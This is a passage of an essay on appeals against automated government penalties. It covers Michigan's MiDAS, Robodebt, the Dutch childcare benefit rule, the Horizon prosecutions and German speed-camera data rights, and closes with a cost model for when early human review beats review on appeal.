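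A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of these cases people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The 85% is therefore the error rate for findings of fraud, and the share of people who hadn't been overpaid was lower. The distinction mattered to Cahoo because the fraud penalty made up four-fifths of her bill.

State auditors found that Michigan judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Applying that failure rate to everyone accused, as Mr Mustard did with London's, would have given a fairly accurate estimate of how many automated findings were wrong. A likely reason is that many people in Michigan didn't appeal because they didn't know about the finding, and whether they knew had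 little to do with whether they were guilty. London drivers, by contrast, usually know about their penalties and choose whether to fight them.

The 44% reversal rate shows how little protection the staff gave. They worked from the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that a missing reply meant fraud. Partway through the review of these cases, the agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A more attentive employee applying the same rule would have reached the same wrong result. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that a phone call would have helped more than a second look at the file.

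Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, complains that critics of government automation keep citing MiDAS as a worst case. He is right that nobody should expect an 85% error rate elsewhere. But other authorities can also make tens of thousands of mistakes while receiving only a few thousand appeals.

### Seven years of litigation

The agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015. It later settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review its findings. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer. In August 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

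People who wanted compensation as well as a refund faced another deadline. In a class action that began in 2015, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that only people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part. This excluded many people affected in the system's first year and a half. The court ruled in 2022 that the remaining claimants could seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False* (2022). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the money, or some $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Most had waited more than eight years by then.

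In the federal case, the appeals court let the claims proceed in 2019 but ruled for the two remaining officials in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Only four plaintiffs were left by then, and the evidence showed that none had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that this process was unlawful, and it didn't decide whether the questionnaires were constitutional.

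The judges gave weight to the notices the agency had sent. But according to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one of the four, Michelle Davison, alleged that she first learned of the finding when the federal tax service wrote to say that her refund was gone. An authority can send every notice the law requires and still penalise someone who did not know about the finding.

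### Child benefit and the flights home through Dublin

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gave families even less warning. In 2025 it suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records could include a departure but not the return. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. Nobody routinely checks passports at the Irish land border, so the records didn't show that they had come back.

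HMRC stopped the families' payments before asking them to prove that they lived in the UK. Thousands had been living there all along. Many had jobs, and HMRC was collecting income tax from their wages every month. It had compared the travel records with payroll records during a trial, but dropped that check when it expanded the programme.

After complaints from families, journalists and members of parliament, HMRC apologised. It restored the payroll check and began giving families a month to reply before it stopped their payments. The payroll check clears working parents without requiring them to appeal or open a letter. The month's notice also helps parents without jobs, but only if they see and answer the letter.

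### What a refund can repair

Whether a refund repairs the harm depends on the person's savings and the length of the wait as well as the amount. A driver with savings who pays £160 in March and gets it back in June loses little besides time, but someone with an empty bank account may miss a rent payment after paying the same amount.

Suppose a family relies on $300 a week in benefits and has $900 saved. If the authority wrongly stops the benefits, the savings last three weeks. A successful appeal in week two puts almost everything right. If the appeal succeeds in week ten, the family gets the same money back, but the landlord may already have started eviction proceedings. A driver who wrongly loses her licence can lose her job within days, and her employer doesn't have to take her back when the authority corrects the mistake.

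The Traffic Penalty Tribunal closes about 72% of its cases within four weeks, which is quick enough for most parking fines but would be too slow for that family. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency took much longer to clear Grant Bauserman. It accused him of fraud in December 2014 and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency didn't accept that he had done nothing wrong until the end of September 2015, almost ten months after accusing him.

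Cahoo and Mendyk both filed for bankruptcy in 2016, and the agency went to court to stop them from clearing their debts to it. It issued a new decision in Cahoo's case about a month after going to court. The bankruptcies may have had other causes too, and most people whom the agency wrongly accused had paid nothing by the time it reviewed their cases. It owed refunds in only 13% of the staff-handled cases it had reversed by May 2017. But a refund doesn't make up for decisions a person may have made because of a debt that nobody had yet collected.

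Even a simple refund can be slow. In early 2026, a High Court judge ordered the London borough of Croydon to remove six zones that restricted through traffic, after hearing that the council had used them mainly to raise money. Nine months later, the council had refunded only 8.5% of the fines, according to *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers’ cash from unlawful LTN fines* (Downes, 2026).

### Pausing the penalty during an appeal

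Suspensive effect, which puts a decision on hold during an appeal, removes much of the harm of waiting. A person who appeals in time keeps her money or benefit until somebody has looked at her case, much as she would with early review.

Suspensive effect, which pauses a penalty during an appeal, does nothing for people who don't appeal. Suppose an authority wrongly stops benefits for 100 people, and seven of them appeal and win, roughly Michigan's rate of appeal. Without suspensive effect, all 100 lose their income and seven get it back later. Suspensive effect protects those seven, but the other 93 still lose their income. A reviewer who caught only half the mistakes before the benefits stopped would protect 50 people. Early review protects more people from a wrongful loss than suspensive effect does if the share of mistakes it catches is higher than the share of wrongly penalised people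 who appeal and win. Where most wrongly penalised people appeal successfully, suspensive effect may protect more of them than a mediocre early check.

An authority can also delay every penalty for a fixed period, whether or not anyone appeals, as HMRC now does by giving a month's notice. This gives people time to object before they lose anything, but if the letter goes to an old address, the payment still stops after a month.

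Pausing penalties during an appeal lets people who did break the rules appeal just to gain time, and the longer the queue, the more time they gain. Michigan had more than 26,000 unemployment appeals waiting for a judge in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An authority with a queue like that has a strong reason to start collecting before appeals are decided.

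The pause on collection also has to work in practice. Bauserman had protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while his case was unresolved. In early 2017, the agency said it would continue to delay collection during fraud appeals (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). A later lawsuit alleged that between 2020 and 2024 the agency had again collected money from people with appeals pending. OpenClassActions' *$55M Michigan Unemployment Insurance Class Action Settlement* also lists allegations that the agency never processed some appeals or later deleted them. The agency denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $55 million, with larger payments for people who could document a bankruptcy, an eviction, a repossession or mental health treatment, according to Top Class Actions' *$55M Michigan unemployment insurance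 class action settlement*.

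## Do appeal bodies correct machine outputs or confirm them?

An appeal filed in time can correct the case, correct the system or only confirm the machine's output, depending on what the appeal body does. A New York driver might be ticketed because of a wrongly mapped bus stop. If the adjudicator goes by the sign at the kerb and cancels the ticket, that corrects her case. If the city then fixes the map and refunds everyone else it fined at that spot, the appeal has also corrected the system. But the adjudicator might look at the same photograph and map as the first reviewer and uphold the ticket, which only confirms the output.

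London's adjudicators found for the driver in 27% of the appeals that authorities contested in 2024–25, so they don't simply confirm the decisions they review. But that figure covers only individual cases and doesn't show whether an authority that lost over a faulty sign then refunded other drivers penalised because of it. Engstrom considers it well known that individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems, and Australia's Robodebt affair is a clear example.

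### Robodebt kept running while people won their appeals

In 2015 the Australian government started a programme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010–11. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, the programme relied heavily on income averaging, which MiDAS had also used in Michigan. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and, unless the person supplied payslips or other evidence, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and recalculated their benefit.

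Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, $13,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, each of her 13 payments appears $200 too high. The software calculates a debt of $2,600, although she owes nothing. Averaging would be accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady jobs seldom claim unemployment benefit.

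People could take these debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members were independent of the welfare department and could decide the case afresh. From 2016 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions, as the minister Bill Shorten later told parliament in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In several 2017 decisions, Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, explained that the department had to prove a debt existed, and that an annual average didn't prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. A claimant's failure to find payslips from six years earlier didn't prove that she owed money either.

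Carney set the debts aside, so the appeals worked for the people who brought them. But the Department of Human Services neither appealed against his decisions nor stopped averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". The tribunal's first tier, where Carney sat, did not publish these decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made them public, and the commission found that the lack of an appeal had shielded the government from bad publicity.

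Giving up an individual case cost the department little. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), or nearly A$2,000 each. A department that lost in private gave up one debt of about that size, while a public ruling against averaging would have put the whole programme at risk. Whether or not officials reasoned this way, an authority that expects to lose on the law has a strong incentive to accept private losses in individual cases and avoid a public ruling.

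Some officials didn't know what the tribunal had decided. Ms Bundy, the manager of the department's appeals branch, admitted to the commission that she had read neither a key ruling nor legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but one lawyer who collected the decisions about averaging would have seen the pattern.

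The Australian government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. That month, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. Tribunal members had been telling the department much the same thing for about three years, but a Federal Court order was public and much harder to ignore.

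Even if the tribunal had ruled for every appellant, it would not have reached many of the people affected. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some recipients could not answer the department's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. To help them, someone had to apply Carney's reasoning to debts that nobody had disputed.

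In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court ruling. It accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Several aim to prevent officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again.

### The Dutch court and all-or-nothing repayment

In the Netherlands, many parents lost their appeals because the highest general administrative court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit. The authority paid the benefit in advance and later checked whether parents had paid for the care, including their own share of the cost. Parents who could prove only some of the payments had to repay the entire benefit. The court, a division of the Raad van State (Council of State), accepted this rule from 2011 until October 2019.

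The Raad van State reviewed its own conduct as a court in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). The statute did not specify what should happen when a parent could account for only part of the money, so the judges had to interpret it. Their early cases mostly involved parents who could prove little or nothing. In one, the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The judges also considered it important that parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause.

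Over time the parents' mistakes became smaller, but the all-or-nothing rule stayed the same. In one case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands. Another family had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174. They owed the full €15,937, whereas they would have owed roughly €2,174 under a proportional rule.

Other judges had objected years earlier. The district court in Rotterdam was already applying a proportional rule and wrote to the higher court to explain why. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court never answered it. The higher court debated the rule intensively that year and again in 2016. Some of its judges and lawyers later said that colleagues had strongly stressed the need for consistent rulings, and that it had been hard to express unease about the results in particular cases.

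The judges also relied too much on what the tax authority told them. When they asked how repayment would affect a family, the authority's representatives always said that parents could pay in 24 affordable monthly instalments unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. But the authority ignored some of a family's other debts when it calculated what the family could afford, so some parents on a payment plan still faced forced collection. Disputes over collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges rarely saw what happened after they upheld a debt.

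From 2015 the judges encouraged settlements, and about 100 cases ended that way. The court kept no register of them and did not tell the lower courts about the practice. In its review, the court concluded that settling individual cases probably kept the judges from changing the rule. The judges seem to have meant well, but the effect was similar to what happened in Robodebt, because families who settled got relief while everyone else remained subject to the rule.

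The court did sometimes rule against the authority. In March 2017 it held that officials had acted carelessly and broken the rules when they abruptly stopped payments in one fraud investigation. The investigation affected 232 families, but only a limited number had taken their cases that far, after losing at both earlier stages. An official at the tax authority wrote a memo in response, but the authority did nothing with the memo, according to a later study by the accounting firm PwC cited in the court's review.

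The authority had also used risk profiles, and some of its investigation methods drew on people's nationality. None of this came to light in the appeals. The review explains that parents did not complain about it, but parents didn't know the profiles existed. The court decided 1,591 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020 without learning about the profiling. It confirmed the repayment rule that officials applied and never examined how the authority chose whom to investigate.

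On 23 October 2019 the court finally reinterpreted the statute and required the authority to weigh the size of a parent's failure against the consequences. It expressly allowed parents who had lost under the old interpretation to ask for a new decision. The government changed its policy, and parliament added hardship provisions to the law. In 2020 the court dealt with only nine childcare benefit cases, and the parties withdrew six of them.

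In its review, the court apologises for failing to protect parents and says it could and should have changed course earlier. It argues that the strict rule suited the early cases, since parents who could prove nothing would have owed the full amount under a proportional rule too. In *De Afdeling Bestuursrechtspraak en de rechtsstatelijke crisis van de Toeslagenaffaire*, Besselink rejects the idea that the judges had followed the legislature's will, arguing that the statute gave no basis for their reading. The court's own survey of the literature found that most legal scholars who had commented thought the reading was wrong, while a minority accepted it. Whether or not the reading was wrong, the court could have changed it well before 2019.

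### Horizon and the presumption that the computer is right

Hundreds of people who ran British post offices lost in court because judges and juries trusted accounting software called Horizon. The software showed shortfalls in their branches, and the state-owned Post Office itself prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Although these were criminal trials rather than appeals against an automatic penalty, they served as a late review because, for most defendants, the trial was the first time anyone independent of the Post Office could examine the shortfall.

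Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. If someone does, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), this presumption replaced section 69 of a 1984 statute in 2000. That section required whoever relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing the section in 1997.

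Suppose Horizon shows £20,000 missing from a branch. The prosecution produces the figures, and the court presumes they are right. The sub-postmaster says she took nothing and can't explain the gap. To make the prosecution prove that Horizon worked, she needs evidence of a possible fault, but the error records belong to the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system. Without them, she can offer only her own testimony.

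The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. It also found that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof by treating shortfalls in unreliable accounts as real losses and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

The problem also arose in civil cases. In 2007 the High Court ruled against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who represented himself in a dispute over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong, and found that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton then faced legal costs of about £321,000.

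The Court of Appeal's findings on disclosure show that the presumption wasn't the only cause, and bringing back section 69 might not have been enough. In 1993, while that section was still in force, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills because she was familiar with how they worked. A Post Office manager could perhaps have given similar evidence about Horizon without knowing about any of its bugs.

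Individual appeals were too slow to clear everyone, so in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed Horizon convictions as a group, without requiring people to appeal. The law may also have cleared some who were guilty. In early 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee said officials had identified 611 people with at least one quashed conviction, and 450 of them had received full compensation.

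### What has happened to the presumption since 2025

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would exclude what the ministry considered mere recordings, including digital photographs and breathalyser readings. Many traffic penalties would fall outside it, because a photograph of a driver using a phone is a recording even if software selected it, and a speed reading looks much like a breathalyser reading.

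The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 because she thought the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the proposal but asked the government to find another solution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of the House of Lords proceedings. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes a briefing in which the law reform group also argued that computer evidence should pass a reliability test before courts admit it.

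A revised version of the amendment came before the Lords on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, complained that the government had had long enough to decide, and the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, called the amendment "extremely important". The government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, but peers objected that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how someone could challenge a faulty system without proper access to it (Parallel Parliament).

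The Ministry of Justice warned, reasonably, that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write the procedure rules, had the same concern. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish that the computer worked in every case involving computer output. The committee still approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay, where such rules would probably belong.

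Some politicians want courts to accept more automated evidence. Westminster Brief's *Automated Enforcement Technology* records a March 2026 Commons question about reviewing the rules so that the authorities could use the latest technology. The minister promised only to keep the rules under review.

Meanwhile, the same argument had reached the Court of Appeal over Capture, the accounting software some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate those affected. The person convicted in that case had already died.

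### A German driver's right to the measurement data

German courts also presume that approved speed cameras work, but a ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court in November 2020 gives drivers a better chance of showing otherwise. The driver in that case had received a fine and a one-month ban after a camera recorded him speeding. He asked for the raw measurement data, which was not in the case file, but the authority refused, and the lower courts upheld the penalty.

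In routine speeding cases, German judges do not examine how the device reached its result. If the device was an approved model and was correctly calibrated and operated, they deduct a margin for measurement error and accept the speed unless there is a concrete sign that something went wrong. The Constitutional Court accepted this shortcut because courts handle so many cases. But it held that a driver who must point to a concrete sign of error needs access to the information that might contain one. Refusing the driver in this case that access had violated his right to a fair trial.

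Suppose a camera reports 130 km/h, and the stored data shows where the car was at each moment. If the car covered 18 metres in half a second, it was travelling at about 130 km/h, so the reading is plausible. If it covered only 15 metres, its speed was 108 km/h, which gives the driver a concrete reason to doubt the reading. The court must then examine the measurement instead of presuming it correct.

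The right applies only if the driver asks in good time and the information relates to his case and is potentially relevant to his defence. He may also have to pay an expert to interpret it, which makes little sense for a small fine. The ruling covers only information that exists. Saarland's constitutional court had gone further in 2019, when it refused to let courts rely on measurements from a Jenoptik speed camera that did not store its raw data. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from drivers who wanted a similar rule for the whole country, because the drivers had not sufficiently explained why the constitution required it.

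Germany and England therefore start from similar presumptions but differ in what information a defendant can obtain. If the sub-postmasters had received Horizon's error records on request, many could have pointed to a possible fault, and the Post Office would have had to prove that the system worked.

### What makes an appeal more than a confirmation?

| | Could it examine the facts afresh? | Could the person see the data? | Who had to prove what? | What happened in similar cases? |
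| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian tribunal on Robodebt | Yes | Enough to show that the debt rested on an average | The department had to prove the debt | The department kept averaging |
| Dutch court before October 2019 | Yes, but it relied heavily on the tax authority | Not the risk profiles | Parents had to prove every payment | The strict rule applied to them too |
| English courts in Horizon cases | Yes, but without the error records | Mostly not | In practice, defendants had to show a fault | Most had to wait for the 2024 law |
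| German courts on speeding since 2020 | Yes, if there is a concrete sign of error | Yes, if the data exists and is relevant | The driver must find a sign of error | Other drivers can request their data |

All of these bodies were independent of the authority, so independence alone was not enough to make them correct mistakes. Independence still matters, because a tribunal member who depends on the government for reappointment takes a risk by repeatedly ruling against it. The Australian government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended in 2017, although that doesn't prove his Robodebt decisions were the reason.

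The burden of proof greatly affected individual results. Carney and the department had much the same evidence, an annual income and no payslips. He set the debt aside because the department had to prove it, while the department treated the missing payslips as the claimant's problem. When nobody can establish what happened, the side that has to prove its case loses. Automated enforcement often produces that situation because an authority may ask questions only years later, when people no longer have their records.

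Access to data matters most when the fault lies inside the system. A Robodebt claimant could successfully challenge a debt based on averaged income without seeing any code, because the flaw was obvious to anyone who knew the method. A sub-postmaster, however, could not find a bug in Horizon without access to the system. Even the power to re-examine the facts helps little if they all come from the authority, as Dutch judges found with the payment plans.

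To correct a system, the authority also has to apply a ruling to people who never appealed. Carney's legal finding was about as clear as one could be, but it changed nothing for people whose cases he didn't hear. The 2019 Dutch ruling affected far more people because the court invited requests to reopen old cases, and both the government and parliament acted on it. A strong precedent can also do harm, as when the same court's earlier rulings bound thousands of families to a bad rule.

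These scandals show that independent review can operate for years without stopping a faulty system, even when the people who appeal keep winning. They can't show how often appeals fail, and Engstrom's objection to arguing from worst cases applies here too. They are well documented because they went badly wrong for years, whereas there is usually no inquiry and little press coverage when an authority loses an appeal, fixes its software and refunds everyone affected.

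These cases also provide little evidence about machine learning. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, and Horizon was accounting software. The Dutch authority's risk profiles were the closest to a modern fraud score, but the appeals never uncovered them. To estimate how often appeals correct systems, researchers would need to take a random sample of successful appeals from many authorities and check whether each authority then reopened other cases affected by the same mistake.

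## When is review on appeal enough?

Robodebt and Horizon show how badly review on appeal can fail. But many automated penalties are small fines, and an authority may have good reasons to review them only when somebody objects. Early checks cost money in every case and let off some people who broke the rules.

### Why appeals can be a cheap way to find mistakes

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should pay for appeals when it could spend the money on making first decisions more accurate. He answered that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. If mostly wronged people appeal, review is concentrated on mistaken decisions. The system also pays for an appeal only when someone brings one, whereas extra care in first decisions costs money in every case.

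Whether only wronged people appeal depends on what an appeal costs and how often the appeal body decides correctly. In an example in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003), winning an appeal is worth $100,000. The appeal court reverses 80% of wrong decisions, but also 30% of right ones. An appeal is therefore worth $80,000 on average to someone who was wronged and $30,000 to someone who wasn't. If it costs $50,000 to bring, only wronged people appeal. If it costs $10,000, everybody appeals, and the state could deter the others with a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody appeals, but with a $50,000 subsidy the wronged people would.

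On this account, appeals are worth having if an appeal costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Shavell supposes that an error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs $150,000 and the court reverses 80% of errors. Each error then costs society $150,000 for the appeal plus an average of $100,000 for errors left uncorrected, or $250,000 in all. That is half what an error would cost without appeals, so it makes sense to spend less on avoiding errors in the first decision. An authority that lets software issue fines and keeps its staff for appeals takes this reasoning to an extreme.

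Reviewing only the penalties that people appeal can save a lot of staff time. London's authorities issued 9.46 million penalty notices in 2024–25, up 13.5% on the year before, according to Moran. Checking each notice for three minutes would take about 473,000 hours, or nearly 300 full-time staff. Adjudicators decided 43,193 appeals, which about 54 people could handle if each took two hours.

Software also applies the same rule to everybody, while reviewers differ. In *How Much of What Quality?* (1980), Mashaw discussed American disability benefits, where some judges granted far more claims than others. He considered a grid that would decide each claim by the person's age, education, work experience and remaining ability to work. It would make results much more consistent, but a claim might depend on whether someone was 44 or 45. Mashaw didn't think this mattered much in cases that could reasonably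 be decided either way. Advocates of human review tend to overlook such problems. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions on algorithmic decisions, found that only a few mentioned the bias, cost and delay that reviewers can introduce, or the difficulty of providing enough reviewers.

Early reviewers also release some guilty people. Wrongly fined drivers can appeal, but nobody corrects a wrongful release because the driver who benefits won't appeal it.

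### Do the right people appeal?

Shavell acknowledges that the cost of appealing may not neatly separate wronged people from the rest, and that people can't always tell whether a decision was wrong. Both problems are common in automated enforcement.

People can't always tell whether a decision against them is wrong. A driver knows if he was holding a wallet rather than a phone, but someone billed for benefits from six years ago may have no idea whether she owes the money. *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2005) models courts in which one side may not learn the truth. In this model, appeals can still remove every error, but under stricter conditions. When the first court has no clear evidence, it may have to rule against the better-informed side, because that side will recognise a wrong ruling and appeal it.

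If a phone photograph is unclear, this would mean fining the driver, much as New South Wales's proposed presumption would have done. But where the authority holds the information, as the Post Office did with Horizon, the same reasoning favours the accused.

Cameron and Kornhauser's earlier model, which they summarise in the same article, also shows why a very cheap appeal can attract guilty people. Suppose a tribunal cancels every penalty whose facts it can't establish, and it establishes them with probability π. A guilty driver expects to save (1 − π) times the fine, so she stays away only if

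π > 1 − (cost of appealing ÷ fine)

If the fine is £160 and an appeal takes £20 worth of effort, the tribunal must find the truth more than 87.5% of the time to deter guilty drivers from appealing. Deterring them is a reasonable argument for requiring some effort, but it doesn't justify London's discount rule, because the prospect of paying £80 more also deters innocent drivers who have no evidence. These drivers may be no more likely to win than guilty ones, in which case no fee can deter only the guilty. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) himself sees substantial obstacles to using fees in practice, partly because legal authorities lack the information to set them.

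Edward Schwartz raised a different objection. If only wronged people appeal, a judge could infer that every appellant is right, but then guilty people would appeal too. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) defended his assumption that judges decide based on what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. That seems a fair description of most tribunals.

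Wealth may affect who benefits from appeals as much as knowledge does. Cook County, Illinois, uses a machine-learning model to set the home values behind its property tax bills, and owners can appeal. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, examined 3.7 million records from 2021 to 2024, 13% of which included an appeal to the assessor. Within the same township, year and property type, an owner whose home was valued at 2.7 times another's was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, the owner of the more expensive home was 23 percentage points more likely to end up with a lower value. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less, but those who did won somewhat larger reductions.

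These appeals were against tax valuations, not penalties, and owners of expensive homes had more tax to save. Liu also couldn't tell how many of the owners who didn't appeal had valuations that were too high. Still, the pattern fits Huq's claim that wealth predicts who appeals, which couldn't be tested with the British tribunals' figures. The difference in who appealed didn't make the final tax values noticeably less fair, because most appeals led to small changes or none.

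The gap between having a right and using it is wider in American civil courts. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, report that most cases now set an institution, such as a bank, landlord or government agency, against an individual without a lawyer. Many of these individuals lose by default. They have formal opportunities to be heard but lack the capacity to use them.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes contesting an algorithmic decision as a series of stages, where failing at any one blocks the challenge. If four in five people get past each of five stages, only about a third complete all five.

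The prospect of appeals can also improve first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that decision-makers take more care when a higher body may reverse them. Software has no reputation to protect, so this works only if the officials who run it notice reversals and mind them. Robodebt's managers could lose in private with few consequences. Even with human judges, the prospect of appeal can make first decisions worse. In a formal model by Hubert, an unbiased judge who dislikes reversal enough favours the side with more resources, and the possibility of appeal lets judges put in less effort.

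### What is an early check worth?

A rough calculation shows when an early check is worth its cost. It adds appeals and the reviewer's mistakes to the earlier version of the *Mathews* test. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fine | Benefit stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | Harm from a wrong penalty that stands | $200 | $5,000 |
| h | Harm from a wrong penalty that an appeal overturns | $40 | $1,000 |
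| a | Share of wrongly penalised people who appeal | 10% | 10% |
| s | Share of those appeals that succeed | 70% | 70% |
| k | Authority's cost per appeal | $60 | $60 |
| r | Early reviewer's catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| c | Cost of one early check | $1.50 | $10 |
| f | Share of true breaches that the reviewer releases | 1% | 1% |
| v | Loss from each such release | $50 | $50 |

Without an early check, the average loss from one wrong flag is

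L = a·s·h + (1 − a·s)·H + a·k

For the fine, 7% of wrongly fined people appeal and win. L is 0.07 × $40 + 0.93 × $200 + 0.1 × $60, or $194.80, which is almost as much as if nobody could appeal.

If e is the share of flags that are wrong, an authority that waits for appeals causes an average loss of e·L per flag. An authority that checks first pays c for each flag, still lets through a share (1 − r) of the wrong ones, and loses v whenever it releases someone who did break the rule. Early review therefore pays when

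r·e·L > c + f·(1 − e)·v

or, solving for e, when e > (c + f·v) ÷ (r·L + f·v). For the fine, that is about 1.7%. Out of 10,000 flags, 170 would be wrong and the reviewer would catch 102 of them, which saves about $19,900. The checks would cost $15,000, and releasing 98 guilty drivers would cost about $4,900, so the two sides roughly cancel out.

For the benefit stop, L is $4,726, and early review saves more than it costs even if only 0.5% of flags are wrong. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 cases would save 30 people from wrongly losing their benefits. This would avoid about $142,000 of loss, while the checks and wrong releases would cost about $105,000.

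Researchers use similar rules to decide when a person should check software's work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends sending an entry to a reviewer if its chance of being wrong exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts the reviewer's mistakes as a cost. Under either rule, a $200 fine needs a different threshold from a decision that affects a person's income.

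### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many flags must be wrong before early review pays.

| Change | Fine | Benefit stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7% | 0.37% |
| Half of wrongly penalised people appeal | 1.9% | 0.48% |
| All of them appeal, and 90% win | 2.9% | 1.20% |
| The check costs twice as much | 3.0% | 0.72% |
| The reviewer releases 5% of true breaches | 3.4% | 0.44% |
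| The reviewer catches only 20% of wrong flags | 5.1% | 1.11% |
| Each wrong release costs $500 | 5.3% | 0.53% |

For the fine, the quality of the early reviewer matters more than how many people appeal. Even a successful appeal leaves $40 of harm and costs the authority $60, so the system is still expensive if everybody appeals. An early reviewer who approves nearly everything is poor value even if few people appeal.

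A reviewer who catches more wrong flags also tends to release more guilty people. The reviewer in the earlier signal detection example caught half the wrong flags and released 1% of guilty people. At that setting, checking fines is worthwhile once 2.0% of flags are wrong. If she tries to catch eight in ten, she releases about 7% of guilty people, and the threshold rises to 3.1%. For benefit stops, the same change lowers the threshold from 0.44% to 0.36%. So a reviewer of small fines should cancel a flag only when it is fairly doubtful, while a reviewer of benefit stops should cancel on less doubt.

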